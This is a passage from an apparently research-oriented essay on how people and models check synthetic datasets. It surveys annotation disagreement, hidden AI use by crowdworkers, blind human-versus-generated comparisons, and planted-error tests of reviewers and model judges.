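Because the overlap was low, the researchers judged 108 of the crowdworkers' annotations. They rated 49 as correct, 4 as partly correct, 17 as having the wrong category, 31 as incorrect and 7 as impossible to decide. The share rated correct, 45%, is close to the models' 49.5%, but the two figures are only roughly comparable. The models' figure includes the propaganda task, which was hard for all of them, and only one researcher judged each annotation. The researchers had also sampled the models' annotations evenly across categories, so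 49.5% is not the rate for a whole dataset.

### Items with more than one reasonable label

Slips alone are unlikely to explain the wrong minimum-wage labels, because combining seven people's answers should cancel out one person's lapse. Many of the sentences were hard to classify without the surrounding discussion. GPT-4o did well in the disputes largely because it more often answered "no argument". These sentences usually sounded argumentative but did not show which side they supported when read out of context, so a crowdworker could guess the side from general knowledge of the debate without being careless.

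Judgements about emotion, morality or offence leave even more room for disagreement. In *Humans Hallucinate Too*, Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues (2025) separate error from legitimate difference with a working definition: a label is reasonable if someone who would have chosen another one can still accept a line of reasoning that leads to it. One of their datasets contains slurs that LGBTQ+ people have reclaimed. Each text has one label for whether it is harmful if the author belongs to the group and another for if the author does not, so the two labels can differ and both be right.

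A majority vote does not settle such cases. Chochlakis and colleagues used models to screen labels for emotions and moral values, and the models rejected combined labels more often than individual annotators' labels. One possible reason is that a vote can produce an answer nobody gave. If one person reads a message as angry and sad, another as angry and afraid, and a third as sad and afraid, each emotion gets two of the three votes, so the combined label lists all three emotions even though no one chose more than two.

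Small ambiguities add up in long texts. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026), a study from Apple, compared independent rounds of human annotation of the same translations. In a 2023 collection of English–German and Chinese–English translations, annotators had marked each error with its category and severity. Two rounds agreed little on which segments contained no errors. Their F1, the number of segments that both rounds called error-free divided by the average number per round, was 0.10. If each round had called 100 segments error-free, they would have had only about 10 in common.

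Most segments were long, often several paragraphs, and a single complaint about wording kept a segment from counting as error-free. The annotators agreed more on major errors (0.45) than on minor ones (0.33), and least on which phrases were awkward (0.19). A spot check that records only whether each long synthetic document is sound would have the same problem, because two reviewers could agree about everything serious and still pass quite different sets of documents.

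### Faults in the instructions

Almaghout and colleagues found much better agreement on error-free segments, at 0.47, in a 2025 collection covering 14 language pairs. Its annotators used a simpler scheme. They marked errors as major or minor without sorting them into detailed categories, and they scored each translation themselves instead of using a formula to calculate the score from the errors.

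The greater consistency may not be due to the simpler instructions, because the languages, texts and annotators also differed. Agreement on minor errors was 0.23, lower than in the 2023 collection. F1 also does not correct for chance, so two rounds that each passed a random half of the segments would score 0.50. The finding that people rarely agree on which translations are error-free therefore holds for one collection, and nobody has yet determined how much of it is due to the scheme.

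Clearer rules might have prevented some of the disputes in the other audits. Kasner and colleagues think more descriptive guidelines could reduce the models' confusion between categories, and vague guidelines may also have contributed to the crowdworkers' 17 category errors. Pietroń and colleagues want dataset creators to publish their rules for borderline statements, so that users can tell whether a label breaks the rules or follows different ones.

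Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, found the source of one fault in the instructions. Hartmann asked 73 people and more than 40 language model configurations to classify uses of "they" in 174 Reddit comments as plural, generic (as in "if a customer complains, give them a refund") or referring to one specific person. Each human participant labelled 48 comments. Hartmann had excluded truly ambiguous comments and compared the reference labels with a colleague's, which gave a kappa of 0.83.

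The best model, Kimi K3, matched the reference labels 94.5% of the time. A majority vote of the local students and the crowdworkers who claimed expertise in English reached 86.2%. Twenty participants whom Hartmann selected for attention and accuracy averaged 78.5%, although one student scored 95.7%. Judged by these scores, most people look like poor annotators, and some probably were. Crowdworkers who claimed expertise in English did no better than those who didn't.

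But people's comments on their choices suggested reasons for some of the errors. The instructions classed "everyone" and "no one" as plural, but many participants seem to have remembered the rule that statements applying to all members of a group are generic, or to have noticed that "everyone" takes a singular verb. The models mostly applied the instruction as written. Hartmann concluded that the categories were inconsistent and revised them for future work.

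The fault explains only a small part of the gap. When Hartmann accepted "generic" as correct for the three affected items, the selected group's average rose from 78.5% to 79.7%. The disagreement was still useful, because a team that relied on models alone might have had no reason to recheck the definition. A teacher model with the same instructions could have repeated the fault in every relevant row of a training set, and a student model could have learned it.

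To use disagreement in this way, researchers have to look at where it occurs, which an average such as kappa doesn't show. Careless errors should be scattered fairly widely. Disagreement that clusters on one kind of item, such as sentences with "everyone", more likely comes from ambiguity or bad instructions, and reviewers' written reasons can help show which.

### Reviewers who use AI

A human baseline can also be partly synthetic. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (404 Media) that several contractors were fired for using AI in work meant to improve OpenAI's models. Such work includes rating and criticising ChatGPT's answers, and a single project can involve more than ten thousand contractors.

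Some contractors review the work of others, partly to catch those who use AI. According to an internal document, these reviewers may not use AI, even for translation or grammar. They also may not use AI detectors, which the document describes as unreliable, and must instead judge the overall pattern of someone's work. They look for signs such as repetitive words, certain punctuation and very quick completion. Mercor, a company that supplies some of the contractors, told Cox that it prohibits AI use and removes anyone it catches. Another rater, who had worked for various AI companies, described choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst. Cox's evidence consists of documents and interviews with four contractors, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

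In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people about drones in July and August 2025 and recorded their typing and pasting. They estimated that under 10% of participants on the platform Prolific had used AI for at least one written answer, compared with more than 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Every participant had an approval rating above 98%, so a high rating did not prevent AI use. Xu and Malkin inferred AI use from signs such as pasted text and could not confirm who had used it.

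The researchers detected no AI use among the Prolific users they asked not to use it. On Mechanical Turk, they disabled copying and pasting, which reduced AI use but also lowered the quality of the answers.

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* Of 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed AI-written ones. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, so less experienced researchers may have missed them. Six of the 44 had kept such answers in their data and treated them like any others. AI-written answers could easily affect checks on synthetic data too, since 58 of the 100 had used crowdworkers to evaluate model outputs and 36 had used them to validate data.

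None of these figures measures AI use in labelling. Reviewers have less reason to ask a chatbot when labelling than when writing text, because clicking on a category takes little effort. But chatbot use is harder to detect in labels, because they have no writing style. The crowdworkers who produced the minimum-wage labels had finished by 2018, before this kind of help existed, but AI use can't be ruled out for recent labels.

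Hidden AI use by reviewers can make a dataset look better by weakening the check. In the earlier example with independent errors, the human reviewer agreed with the teacher on 78% of the items and contradicted 85 of its 100 mistakes. Suppose the reviewer secretly gets the labels for a random 30% of the items from the teacher model, which repeats its earlier answers. Agreement rises to about 85%, but the reviewer contradicts only about 60 of the mistakes. If the reviewer uses a different model, the damage depends on how many mistakes that model shares with the teacher.

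### When a model overrules a person

Almaghout and colleagues describe a case in which using a strong model to correct human labels would have made the labels much worse. They compared human and model scores for translations from English into Egyptian Arabic, about 60% of which were actually in Modern Standard Arabic. The instructions were to give a score of zero to any translation in the wrong language or variety. The human raters did so consistently, with a Krippendorff's alpha above 0.90 for every type of text.

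Four models received the same instruction but gave these translations high scores. The translations were accurate but in the wrong variety of Arabic. Alpha between the models and the annotators was negative, meaning they disagreed more than expected by chance. Letting the four models outvote the annotators would have replaced correct labels with wrong ones on more than half of the items.

A model's errors can also favour one side of a debate. With one of the prompts Pietroń and colleagues tried, Llama 3.3 70B misclassified 53.8% of the arguments for the death penalty but only 5.6% of the arguments against it. When it mistook a neutral sentence for an argument, it nearly always labelled it "against". Some of the human labels used to score the model may be wrong, but random annotator errors would hardly produce such a lopsided result. A developer who used this model to clean a training set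 could lose many examples of one position, and a reviewer reading items one at a time would be unlikely to notice.

Hartmann's best model labelled every plural "they" correctly but did significantly worse on the newer use of the word for one specific person. Its corrections would therefore be least dependable where usage is changing.

The same caution applies to the 26% error rate in the DataRubrics audit, because the researchers used a model's outputs to re-examine the annotations. The true rate could be higher if the experts and the model made the same mistakes and the researchers missed them. It could be lower if the researchers sided with the model on ambiguous papers.

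Chochlakis and colleagues warn that checking labels against a model's own predictions treats every different perspective as invalid. To give the existing label a better chance, they put a text and its label among the examples in the prompt, then ask the model to label that same text. If the model gives a different label when it could simply copy the existing one, they take this as a sign that the existing label is unreasonable. To test the method, they replaced the real labels with random ones. The stronger models copied the random labels far less often than the real ones, and on one emotion dataset their answers were closer to the original human labels than to the random labels in the prompt. This shows that the method can reject random labels, but it may also reject a rare but well-founded reading, because what the model learned in training still determines which labels it copies.

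A safer use of a model is to find labels that people should re-examine. Almaghout and colleagues found that two rounds of human annotations of English–Hindi and English–Thai translations agreed about as much as chance would produce, or less. Gemini 2.5 Flash's labels matched one round much better than the other, and the researchers suggest that such a gap can flag a faulty round. The gap can't show which round is faulty, though. A closer match could mean that the annotators were more careful, but it could also mean that they made the same mistakes as the model or had used a model themselves.

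## Blind comparisons of human-written and generated data

In a blind comparison, reviewers judge a mix of human-written and generated items by the same criteria, without knowing which are which. Developers often use a small test of this kind as evidence of a dataset's quality. For example, *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable AI behaviour, asked seven people to pick out the human prompt from pairs of real and rewritten ones.

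Hiding the source matters because people mark down what they believe a machine wrote. In *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions*, Laupichler, Eigster and colleagues (2026) gave 145 medical students in Bonn a practice exam with 20 questions by a lecturer and 20 by GPT-4o. One block was labelled as the lecturer's and the other as ChatGPT's, but each contained ten questions from each source. The ChatGPT label cut the odds of a higher rating for wording by about 43%, regardless of who had written the question. A blind design removes this prejudice, but reviewers still judge only one item or one pair at a time.

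### Student programs with a single bug

In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, Keramati, Cao and colleagues (2026) set out to generate realistic student mistakes for building and testing automated tutors. They took programs that 410 introductory Java students submitted in 2019 and kept those that compiled but gave wrong results. They then asked five models to write incorrect programs for the same 37 problems. The generated programs in the blind test came from Claude Sonnet 4, which criticised and rewrote its own output for up to four rounds.

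Two annotators reviewed 205 authentic programs and 196 generated ones. For each program, they guessed the source, rated from 1 to 5 how well the error reflected a genuine beginner's misconception, and sorted the main fault into one of eight categories. They mistook 164 of the generated programs (83.7%) for student work. The generated programs also had a higher mean plausibility score than the authentic ones, 4.27 against 3.78. Keramati and colleagues concluded that the generated errors were "functionally indistinguishable from authentic student errors".

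The fault categories, though, show that the two sets were quite different:

| Main fault | Student programs | Generated programs |
|---|---|---|
| Condition logic (a wrong test in an "if" or "while") | 24.9% | 46.4% |
| Boundary (off by one, edge cases) | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Concept (misunderstood problem) | 14.6% | 16.8% |
| Method (misused built-in function) | 9.3% | 5.6% |
| Infinite loop | 1.5% | 0.5% |
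| Variable scope | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| Type | 3.9% | 0.5% |
| Other | 28.3% | 7.1% |

One way to put a single number on the mismatch is to add up the differences between the two columns, ignoring their signs, and halve the total:

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i| \approx 0.34$$

About a third of the generated programs would have to change category to match the students' mix. This figure is approximate because the generated column adds up to only 98.8%. Chance explains little of the difference, since two random samples of these sizes from a single source would typically differ by about 0.09.

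Apart from condition logic, the biggest gap is in "Other", which holds errors that fit no single named type, such as a wrong overall approach or several slips in one program. Keramati and colleagues think this gap explains the plausibility scores. The annotators gave high marks to errors they could recognise as a single misconception. A program with three tangled mistakes scored lower because it is hard to recognise as any particular misconception, even though a real student wrote it.

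The prompt partly explains the difference, because it required exactly one logical error per program. A looser prompt might have produced messier code. But a scope error is also a single error, and the annotators found 11 among the student programs and none among the generated ones. By the $3/n$ rule, the rate of scope errors in generated programs could still be as high as 1.5%.

The 83.7% is hard to interpret because the paper does not report how often the annotators took *student* programs for student work. If that figure was also about 84%, they couldn't tell the sources apart, but if it was 98%, they could to some extent. An annotator who answered "student" every time would have reached 100%. Only one person categorised each program, except for ambiguous cases that the two discussed, and there was no measure of agreement. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but because the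 annotators didn't know the source, random errors would tend to shrink the difference between the columns rather than create it.

Automated measurements in the same paper suggest that the rounds of self-criticism made Claude's programs more like students' programs but less varied. Keramati and colleagues counted the edits needed to turn each generated program into the most similar student program. Claude averaged 16.35 edits with self-criticism, compared with 22.48 for a plain prompt. The average distance between Claude's own programs for the same problem also fell, from 63.33 to 46.89.

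The closeness measure only finds the nearest student program to each generated program, so a generator that made the same common mistake every time would score very well. Finding the nearest generated program to each student program would show which student mistakes were missing from the generated data.

### Reading questions that were valid but easier

*What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) studied test data, not training data. It used GPT-4 Turbo from April 2024, which is much weaker than current models, to recreate parts of two reading tests based on Wikipedia passages. CondaQA questions are about what follows from a negated statement, and DROP questions require counting, comparing or calculating. Both tests also contain edits, which are small changes to a passage or question that show whether a model really understood the original. A *compositional*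 edit in DROP adds a step to the question. For example, a question about how much more one painting cost than another might be changed to how much more it cost than two others combined.

Getting the model to follow the annotation rules took many attempts. After each prompt change, one researcher checked 16 outputs. The sixth version for DROP questions scored 16 out of 16, but only 88.7% of a larger sample of 115 were valid. This is not very surprising, because a prompt with that validity rate would produce 16 clean items in a row about 15% of the time, and by the $3/n$ rule, a clean sample of 16 is compatible with a fault rate of nearly 19%. Picking the prompt because of its score on 16 items makes a lucky score more likely. For compositional edits, the chosen prompt's validity rate fell from 81.2% to 65%.

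Sixteen researchers in natural language processing, including doctoral students, acted as dataset creators. They saw a human-written item and a generated one in random order and chose the one that better met the specification. They preferred the generated items more often in five of the six kinds of comparison. For DROP questions, they chose the generated item in 25% of comparisons and the human-written one in 18.8%, and the rest were ties.

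DROP compositional edits were the exception. Reviewers preferred the human version 34.4% of the time and the generated version 18.8%. The researcher who checked the generated edits found many of them faulty and accepted only 53.1%. Among the edits that both this researcher and the reviewer considered valid, the generated version was preferred 29.4% of the time and the human version 17.6%. But that comparison favors the model, because it excludes the model's failures but not the human writers'.

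The preferences were also slight. Based on the percentages, generated items won about 56 of the 188 comparisons and human items about 50. This is good evidence that careful reviewers saw no advantage in the human items, but not that they strongly preferred the generated ones.

Gill and colleagues then gave both versions to five models. They included a generated question only if it was valid and at least two of three crowdworkers gave the same answer to it.

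| | CondaQA accuracy, human / generated | CondaQA all versions right, human / generated | DROP score, human / generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 / 79.7 | 39.5 / 45.5 | 59.3 / 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 / 84.1 | 37.2 / 47.7 | 61.7 / 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 / 83.1 | 41.9 / 52.3 | 74.3 / 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 / 81.4 | 51.2 / 36.4 | 50.5 / 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 / 76.3 | 39.5 / 38.6 | 57.9 / 75.8 |

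The middle column gives the share of questions that a model answered correctly for the original passage and all three edited versions. The DROP score measures word overlap with the right answer.

Every model scored higher on the generated questions than on the human-written ones by the two simpler measures. Llama was the clear exception on the stricter CondaQA measure, where it dropped from first place to last, while GPT-4o rose from last to second. Choosing a model on the generated set would therefore have led to a different choice than using the human-written set.

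The procedure and chance may partly explain Llama's drop. Each set had only about 44 groups of passages, and the models saw all the versions of a passage in one conversation. When each passage had its own conversation, Llama scored 27.9% on the human set and 27.3% on the generated one, and o3-mini scored highest on both. GPT-4o still rose from last place to third, so the order of the models changed under both procedures.

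The DROP gap of 17 to 24 points also deserves less weight. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on the human questions in this comparison but 83.1 on 1,000 human questions from the wider test, close to its 84.8 on the generated set. The human questions in the comparison, which other researchers had earlier picked for editing, were unusually hard. The original DROP writers also had to produce questions that an early reading model couldn't answer, a condition that Gill and colleagues did not impose on GPT-4 Turbo. The CondaQA gap is smaller but doesn't have these problems.

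An example from CondaQA shows that a valid question can be easy. The passage describes a southern pole star that lies more than one degree from the pole and is barely visible on a clear night. The human-written question asks whether inexperienced sailors could easily use it on a cloudless night to find their direction to within one degree. The generated question asks whether navigators could rely on it under cloudy or light-polluted skies. Both ask about an implication of the passage, but the star's faintness is enough to answer the generated question. Human-written questions were also longer, averaging 27 words, compared with 18 for generated ones.

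### Census tables with visible contradictions

Reviewers did better in an experiment on tabular records. In *LLM-as-a-Discriminator*, Slokom, Slokom and Kante (2026) tested whether an outsider could recognise synthetic data released by an organisation to protect people's privacy. The generators were statistical programs and small neural networks, not language models. Each trial showed a 20-row table, all real or all synthetic, from one of two US census datasets.

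Two annotators each judged whether 120 tables were real or synthetic. Their score was the lower of their accuracy on real tables and their accuracy on synthetic tables, so nobody could do well by always giving the same answer. Together they scored 66.4%, although one was much better than the other.

The small Llama 3.1 8B scored close to zero. It labeled 98.3% of the tables from one dataset real and every table from the other synthetic. Labeling every table synthetic would have looked like perfect detection on a test with only synthetic tables. This is why it matters that the Java experiment lacks a figure for authentic programs. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 100% for most combinations of dataset and generator, but on only 8 to 12 tables each, because most of the planned calls to the models failed.

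Annotators and Gemini found the same kinds of clue. In some synthetic rows, the code for a person's education didn't match the named level. One generator paired "never married" with "husband" in 4.5% of its rows, so a reviewer would rarely see the contradiction in a single random row, but about 60% of 20-row tables would contain it. A simple statistical classifier was right only 53.8% of the time on individual rows from the same generator, probably because it weighed each column separately and every value was normal by itself.

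These are plain item errors, and blind reviewers can find them because they break a rule the reviewers know. The generated Java programs and reading questions mostly followed their rules, often more closely than the human-written items did.

### Why tidy items do well

A reviewer with written criteria checks whether each item fits them. The teacher model usually works from the same criteria, and filters often discard items that don't meet them, so the remaining items fit well. Human writers interpret instructions more loosely, add details and combine several ideas. Gill and colleagues believe the human items in their study were still valid, but that reviewers noticed small departures from the definitions when they saw those items next to generated ones that followed the definitions more closely.

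Familiarity may add to the effect. *Verbalized Sampling* argues that annotators systematically favour familiar text, a tendency it calls *typicality bias*, and reports evidence for it in the preference data that developers use to train chatbots. The same bias would lead annotators to favour a textbook bug over a confusing one.

Item ratings can't correct for this by themselves. If a reviewer gives item $x_i$ the rating $r(x_i)$, a dataset's average is

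$$\bar{r} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r(x_i)$$

No term in the average depends on how one item relates to another, so the dataset with the highest possible average would be $n$ copies of the best-rated item. In the Java experiment, a condition-logic error was as plausible the ninetieth time an annotator saw one as it was the first, although by then the generated set contained far too many.

Difficulty is also easy to miss because it depends on who is answering and takes many answers to measure. In the Bonn exam, students answered 77% of GPT-4o's questions correctly but only 48% of the lecturer's. They still rated GPT-4o's questions as slightly more relevant to their exam preparation and showed no clear preference for either source's wording. Neither rating measured difficulty. The easier questions were no worse at separating strong students from weak ones, so the difference in difficulty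 may not have mattered much for an exam.

Generated questions can be about as difficult as human-written ones. In *Psychometric properties and detectability of GPT-4o–generated multiple-choice questions*, Linde, Fichter and colleagues (2026) gave 24 human-written and 24 generated questions to 128 medical students and physicians. Participants answered 65% of the human-written questions and 67% of the generated ones correctly, and guessed the source no better than chance. *Can students identify AI?*, a study of an exam at Saarland University, also found no difference in difficulty, although students there recognised the source somewhat more often than chance.

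Reviewers can still miss other faults. In *Assessing the Utility of AI Versus Human-Created MCQs in Pediatric Medical Education*, 56% of the generated questions did not adequately separate strong students from weak ones, compared with 26% of the human-written questions. Expert ratings would not reliably find such questions. In the study by Linde and colleagues, the four experts barely agreed about which questions were suitable (intraclass correlation 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement) or well designed for teaching (0.07).

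### Better criteria

One could object that the reviewers were asked the wrong questions. If Keramati and colleagues had told their annotators that real beginners often make several mistakes at once, the student programs would probably have scored higher. Gill and colleagues could have asked their reviewers which question was harder.

Better criteria would help reviewers find faults in the items they see, but not notice items that are missing. In *What Don't You Understand?* (2026), expert reviewers rated 93.8% of generated student misconceptions "Excellent" for qualities such as plausibility and clarity, but they did not judge whether the list was complete. One reviewer commented that some students might simply not have read the instructions. The model had listed only conceptual misunderstandings, as prompted, so the reviewer had to know from experience that another explanation was possible.

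A difficulty rating would only partly predict which questions a model gets wrong. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), models correctly answered 60% of French trivia questions labelled beginner and 48% of those labelled expert. But on topics unfamiliar to the models, they did little better than guessing at every level, while people's scores fell gradually. *The Shared Word* (2026) reports the opposite mismatch, with GPT-5.6 Sol solving 72.5% of the 43 Dutch word puzzles that all three human attempts had got wrong.

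Asking a model to estimate difficulty for people doesn't solve the problem either. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that models' estimates agreed with each other more than with human results. A developer can better judge how hard a dataset is for a particular student model by running that model on a sample.

The wording of a criterion can also make judgements worse. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) asked small open models to compare short stories. When asked which story was better, every model reliably preferred a real story to the same words in random order. The fine-tuned models failed this check when asked which was more creative, and one chose the scrambled words 87% of the time. The judges in this study were models rather than people, but a model also filtered the HumanLLM data.

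### Statistics on the whole dataset

Comparing summary statistics for generated and real data can reveal mismatches that rating individual items can't. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia and Gawlik, 2026) compared 1,851 generated test questions for a university chatbot with 322 questions that students said they had recently needed answered. The generated questions averaged 15.7 words and the real ones 6.8. The three most common topics accounted for 37% of the generated questions and 59% of the real ones.

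The mismatch affected which search method looked best. The method that did best on the generated questions found the right page among its top five results 89.6% of the time. On the real questions it did so 52.7% of the time, no better than the alternatives, and it took eight times as long as the fastest one.

The generated questions were more evenly spread than the real ones, so a score based only on variety would have wrongly favoured them. Comparing them with real questions exposed the problem. The reference sample can be much smaller than the dataset, so this comparison is feasible even where human data are scarce.

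Researchers also have general measures of variety. The Vendi score, which *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals* (2026) describes as the effective number of distinct samples, starts with a table of how similar every item is to every other. With $\lambda_i$ as the eigenvalues of that table, scaled to add up to 1, the score is

$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

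Four identical items score 1, two unrelated pairs of identical items score 2, and four completely unrelated items score 4. The score depends on what counts as similar. *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery* (2026) warns that it varies strongly with the numerical representation of the items and can be biased by the size of the dataset. If the representation mostly captured the exercise topic, two Java programs with different bugs could count as near-duplicates.

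Developers can choose the attributes they care about and generate items to cover them. *CoverSynth* (2026) did this for search questions, and its questions were more varied than the reference sets in all five collections it covered. This is good evidence that teacher models can produce varied data when the pipeline is designed to elicit it. But part of the comparison used *CoverSynth*'s own list of user types, which doesn't measure other kinds of variation in the human questions.

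Some kinds of sameness in generated data are hard to list in advance. Stanford's *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?* describes generated replies to a Reddit post that seem promising one at a time. Over many replies, though, the model agrees or disagrees with the post for very similar reasons. A count of agreements and disagreements could look perfectly balanced and still miss this. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) note in *Artificial Hivemind* that scalable ways to measure the variety of model outputs remain limited, especially outside narrow tasks.

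Summary statistics can mislead a reviewer. In one part of the experiment by Slokom and colleagues, the tables came with averages, correlations and other figures for the whole dataset. For one of the two census datasets, Gemini recognised every synthetic table without these figures, but with them it recognised none from one generator and a quarter from another. The test used very few tables, but the likely reason is that the synthetic data had realistic totals, which made the contradictions in the rows seem less important.

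The Java fault table may be the most practical model for a check. Annotators reviewed items one at a time, but because they recorded the kind of error as well as how plausible it was, their reviews also produced a statistic about the whole set. This doesn't require many items. A random sample of 60 would miss a fault as common as scope errors were among students (5.4%) only about 4% of the time. But a table like this compares only named categories. More than a quarter of the student programs were in "Other", and the generated set could lack whole kinds of mistake within that category without the percentages showing it.

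## Tests with errors planted on purpose

Researchers can measure how many faults reviewers miss by inserting known faults into otherwise sound items and counting how many each reviewer finds. Blind comparisons can't measure this because they only show which items reviewers prefer. The share of inserted faults a reviewer finds is that reviewer's sensitivity, which the correction for imperfect reviewers requires. Researchers can calculate it without trusting the reviewers' own labels, because they know where the faults are.

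### How the test works

In 2025, Biro and colleagues tested whether doctors notice errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*, 20 primary care physicians each saw 18 patient messages with draft replies, four of which contained errors, and could edit each draft before "sending" it.

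Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians did not adequately deal with the errors. If that range covers each of the four errors separately, sensitivity was between 25% and 35%. Physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, so some of them edited a draft but left the error in. Yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe, which shows that reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to what they miss.

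Sensitivity also depends on the reviewer and the type of error. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026) describes a pretest in which a programmer and two clinical psychologists read a software specification with three planted problems. The researchers asked them to identify any problems but did not say that some had been planted. All three noticed the ethical problem, a hidden form of surveillance. Only the programmer noticed the security hole, and nobody clearly identified the logical contradiction. Three people are too few for a reliable rate, but a single average sensitivity would have hidden these differences between reviewers and between problems.

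A developer can use planted errors to estimate how many natural ones remain. Suppose a reviewer finds 12 of 20 planted errors and 15 natural ones that turn out to be real. At a sensitivity of 60%, there would be about 15 / 0.6 = 25 natural errors in total, leaving 10 undiscovered. With only 20 planted errors, though, the 95% interval for the sensitivity runs from 39% to 78%, so the total could be from 19 to 39, even before allowing for chance in how many natural errors the reviewer found. The calculation also assumes that natural errors are as easy to find as planted ones.

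### Bugs that people inserted into code

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used this design at OpenAI to test the contractors who checked ChatGPT's training data. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each one. They were also supposed to check that a model critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, although the researchers did not strictly enforce this. Other contractors and several models then reviewed the code. Raters who knew what the bug was, but not who or what had written the review, judged whether each review mentioned it.

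The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per review. The models still caught substantially more of the bugs. McAleese and colleagues give three reasons. The most important is that people made fewer comments. People also sometimes didn't know a particular software library, and some bugs were hard to spot.

Knowing the bug also made the raters' job easier. They agreed more often on whether a review mentioned a specified bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained trivial complaints.

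A test that counts only the planted bugs found favours a checker who complains about everything. The models reported more imaginary bugs and trivial faults than people did, and the chance of catching a real bug rose with the number of claims in a review. A fair test therefore also needs error-free items, to measure specificity. These are harder to obtain than planted errors, because an unmodified answer may already contain an error nobody planted.

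The researchers also ran a critic on real ChatGPT training data that one contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Second contractors who re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. The 24% is not an error rate for the whole dataset, because the critic selected suspicious answers and a confident critique may have swayed some contractors. Still, the gap suggests that a second human reader misses many of the same faults as the first.

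McAleese and colleagues proposed having models insert the errors in future, partly so that the errors would be more like a model's natural mistakes. Researchers have since done this. In FormalRx, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 altered the Lean statements.

### Answers that a model corrupted

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) tested model judges, not human reviewers. The results still matter for training data because pipelines such as HumanLLM's rely on a model to filter data that people have no time to read.

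The researchers started with 500 difficult questions from real users, on subjects such as programming, mathematics and logic, and answers from OpenAI's o3. Gemini 3 Flash then wrote four faulty versions of each answer, 2,000 in all. One reversed a cause and its effect, one left out an essential detail, one swapped a name or number for a related one, and one inverted a logical condition. In one example of an omission, a database command that should delete only inactive accounts deletes every account.

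People checked 64 of the corrupted answers and confirmed that 92% were invalid. For creative writing the figure was only 59%, so the main results exclude that category. An attempt to plant an error can fail, and counting failed attempts as misses would make a checker look worse than it is.

The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose the original answer over the corrupted one at least 96.6% of the time for every type of corruption when it received both together. But the two versions were almost identical, so any difference between them showed where the error was. A reviewer of synthetic data usually sees only one version.

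A harder test had a model rewrite each corrupted answer twice, once with a user's complaint about it and once without. Gemini 3 Flash had also written these complaints, imitating a hurried user. Complaints that explained the fix raised the share of answers repaired from 86.3% to 95.6% with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviser, and from 49.2% to 80.8% with the much smaller Qwen3-8B. (Elsewhere the paper gives 42.7% and 77.9% for Qwen.) Even telling the reviser only that the answer was wrong raised the repair rate by about 3 points for Gemini and 10 for Qwen.

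Don-Yehiya and colleagues then selected the cases where only the revision made with feedback fixed the fault, and asked the judge which of the two revisions was better. They did the same with 1,000 examples from real conversations, using messages in which users complained about or corrected an answer. The table shows how often the judge preferred the repaired version.

| Model that revised the answers | Planted errors | Real conversations |
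|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.6% of 205 | 34.0% of 215 |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.8% of 574 | 54.0% of 274 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro also labeled which revisions were repaired, this time with access to the complaint. Human checks of these labels gave a kappa of 0.81 for the planted errors but only 0.24 for the real conversations, so the right-hand column is much weaker evidence.

A few wrong labels could also distort the 54.6%, because it is based on only 205 of the 2,000 cases. Gemini repaired about 1,730 answers without feedback. If 2% of those were wrongly labeled as failures, about 35 of the 205 cases should have been excluded. Even if the judge had rejected the feedback version in all 35, it would have been right in only about 66% of the remaining cases.

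Style seems to be part of the explanation. Revisions made with feedback more often changed an answer's facts, logic or completeness, while revisions made without feedback more often changed its tone and formatting. The judge often preferred the more polished answer that still contained the error.

The judge also did worse on faults that a model could not repair alone. When Gemini 3 Flash judged pairs of revisions by Qwen, it chose the repaired version 87.7% of the time if it had fixed the same fault without help, and 72.2% if it had needed feedback. Some faults may be hard for any judge. Even so, if a developer asks a model to correct its data and then check the corrections, the model will tend to miss the same faults both times.

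The users' messages helped models find problems they had missed without them. With this feedback, Gemini 3 Flash resolved 89% of the complaints in the real conversations, up from 70%, and Qwen resolved 53%, up from 26%. A user may have run the code or know a fact that isn't in the conversation. But many messages only express a preference, such as asking for a vegan recipe when the original request was for any recipe. Gemini 3 Flash classed 47.9% of the feedback as useful to everyone asking the same question.

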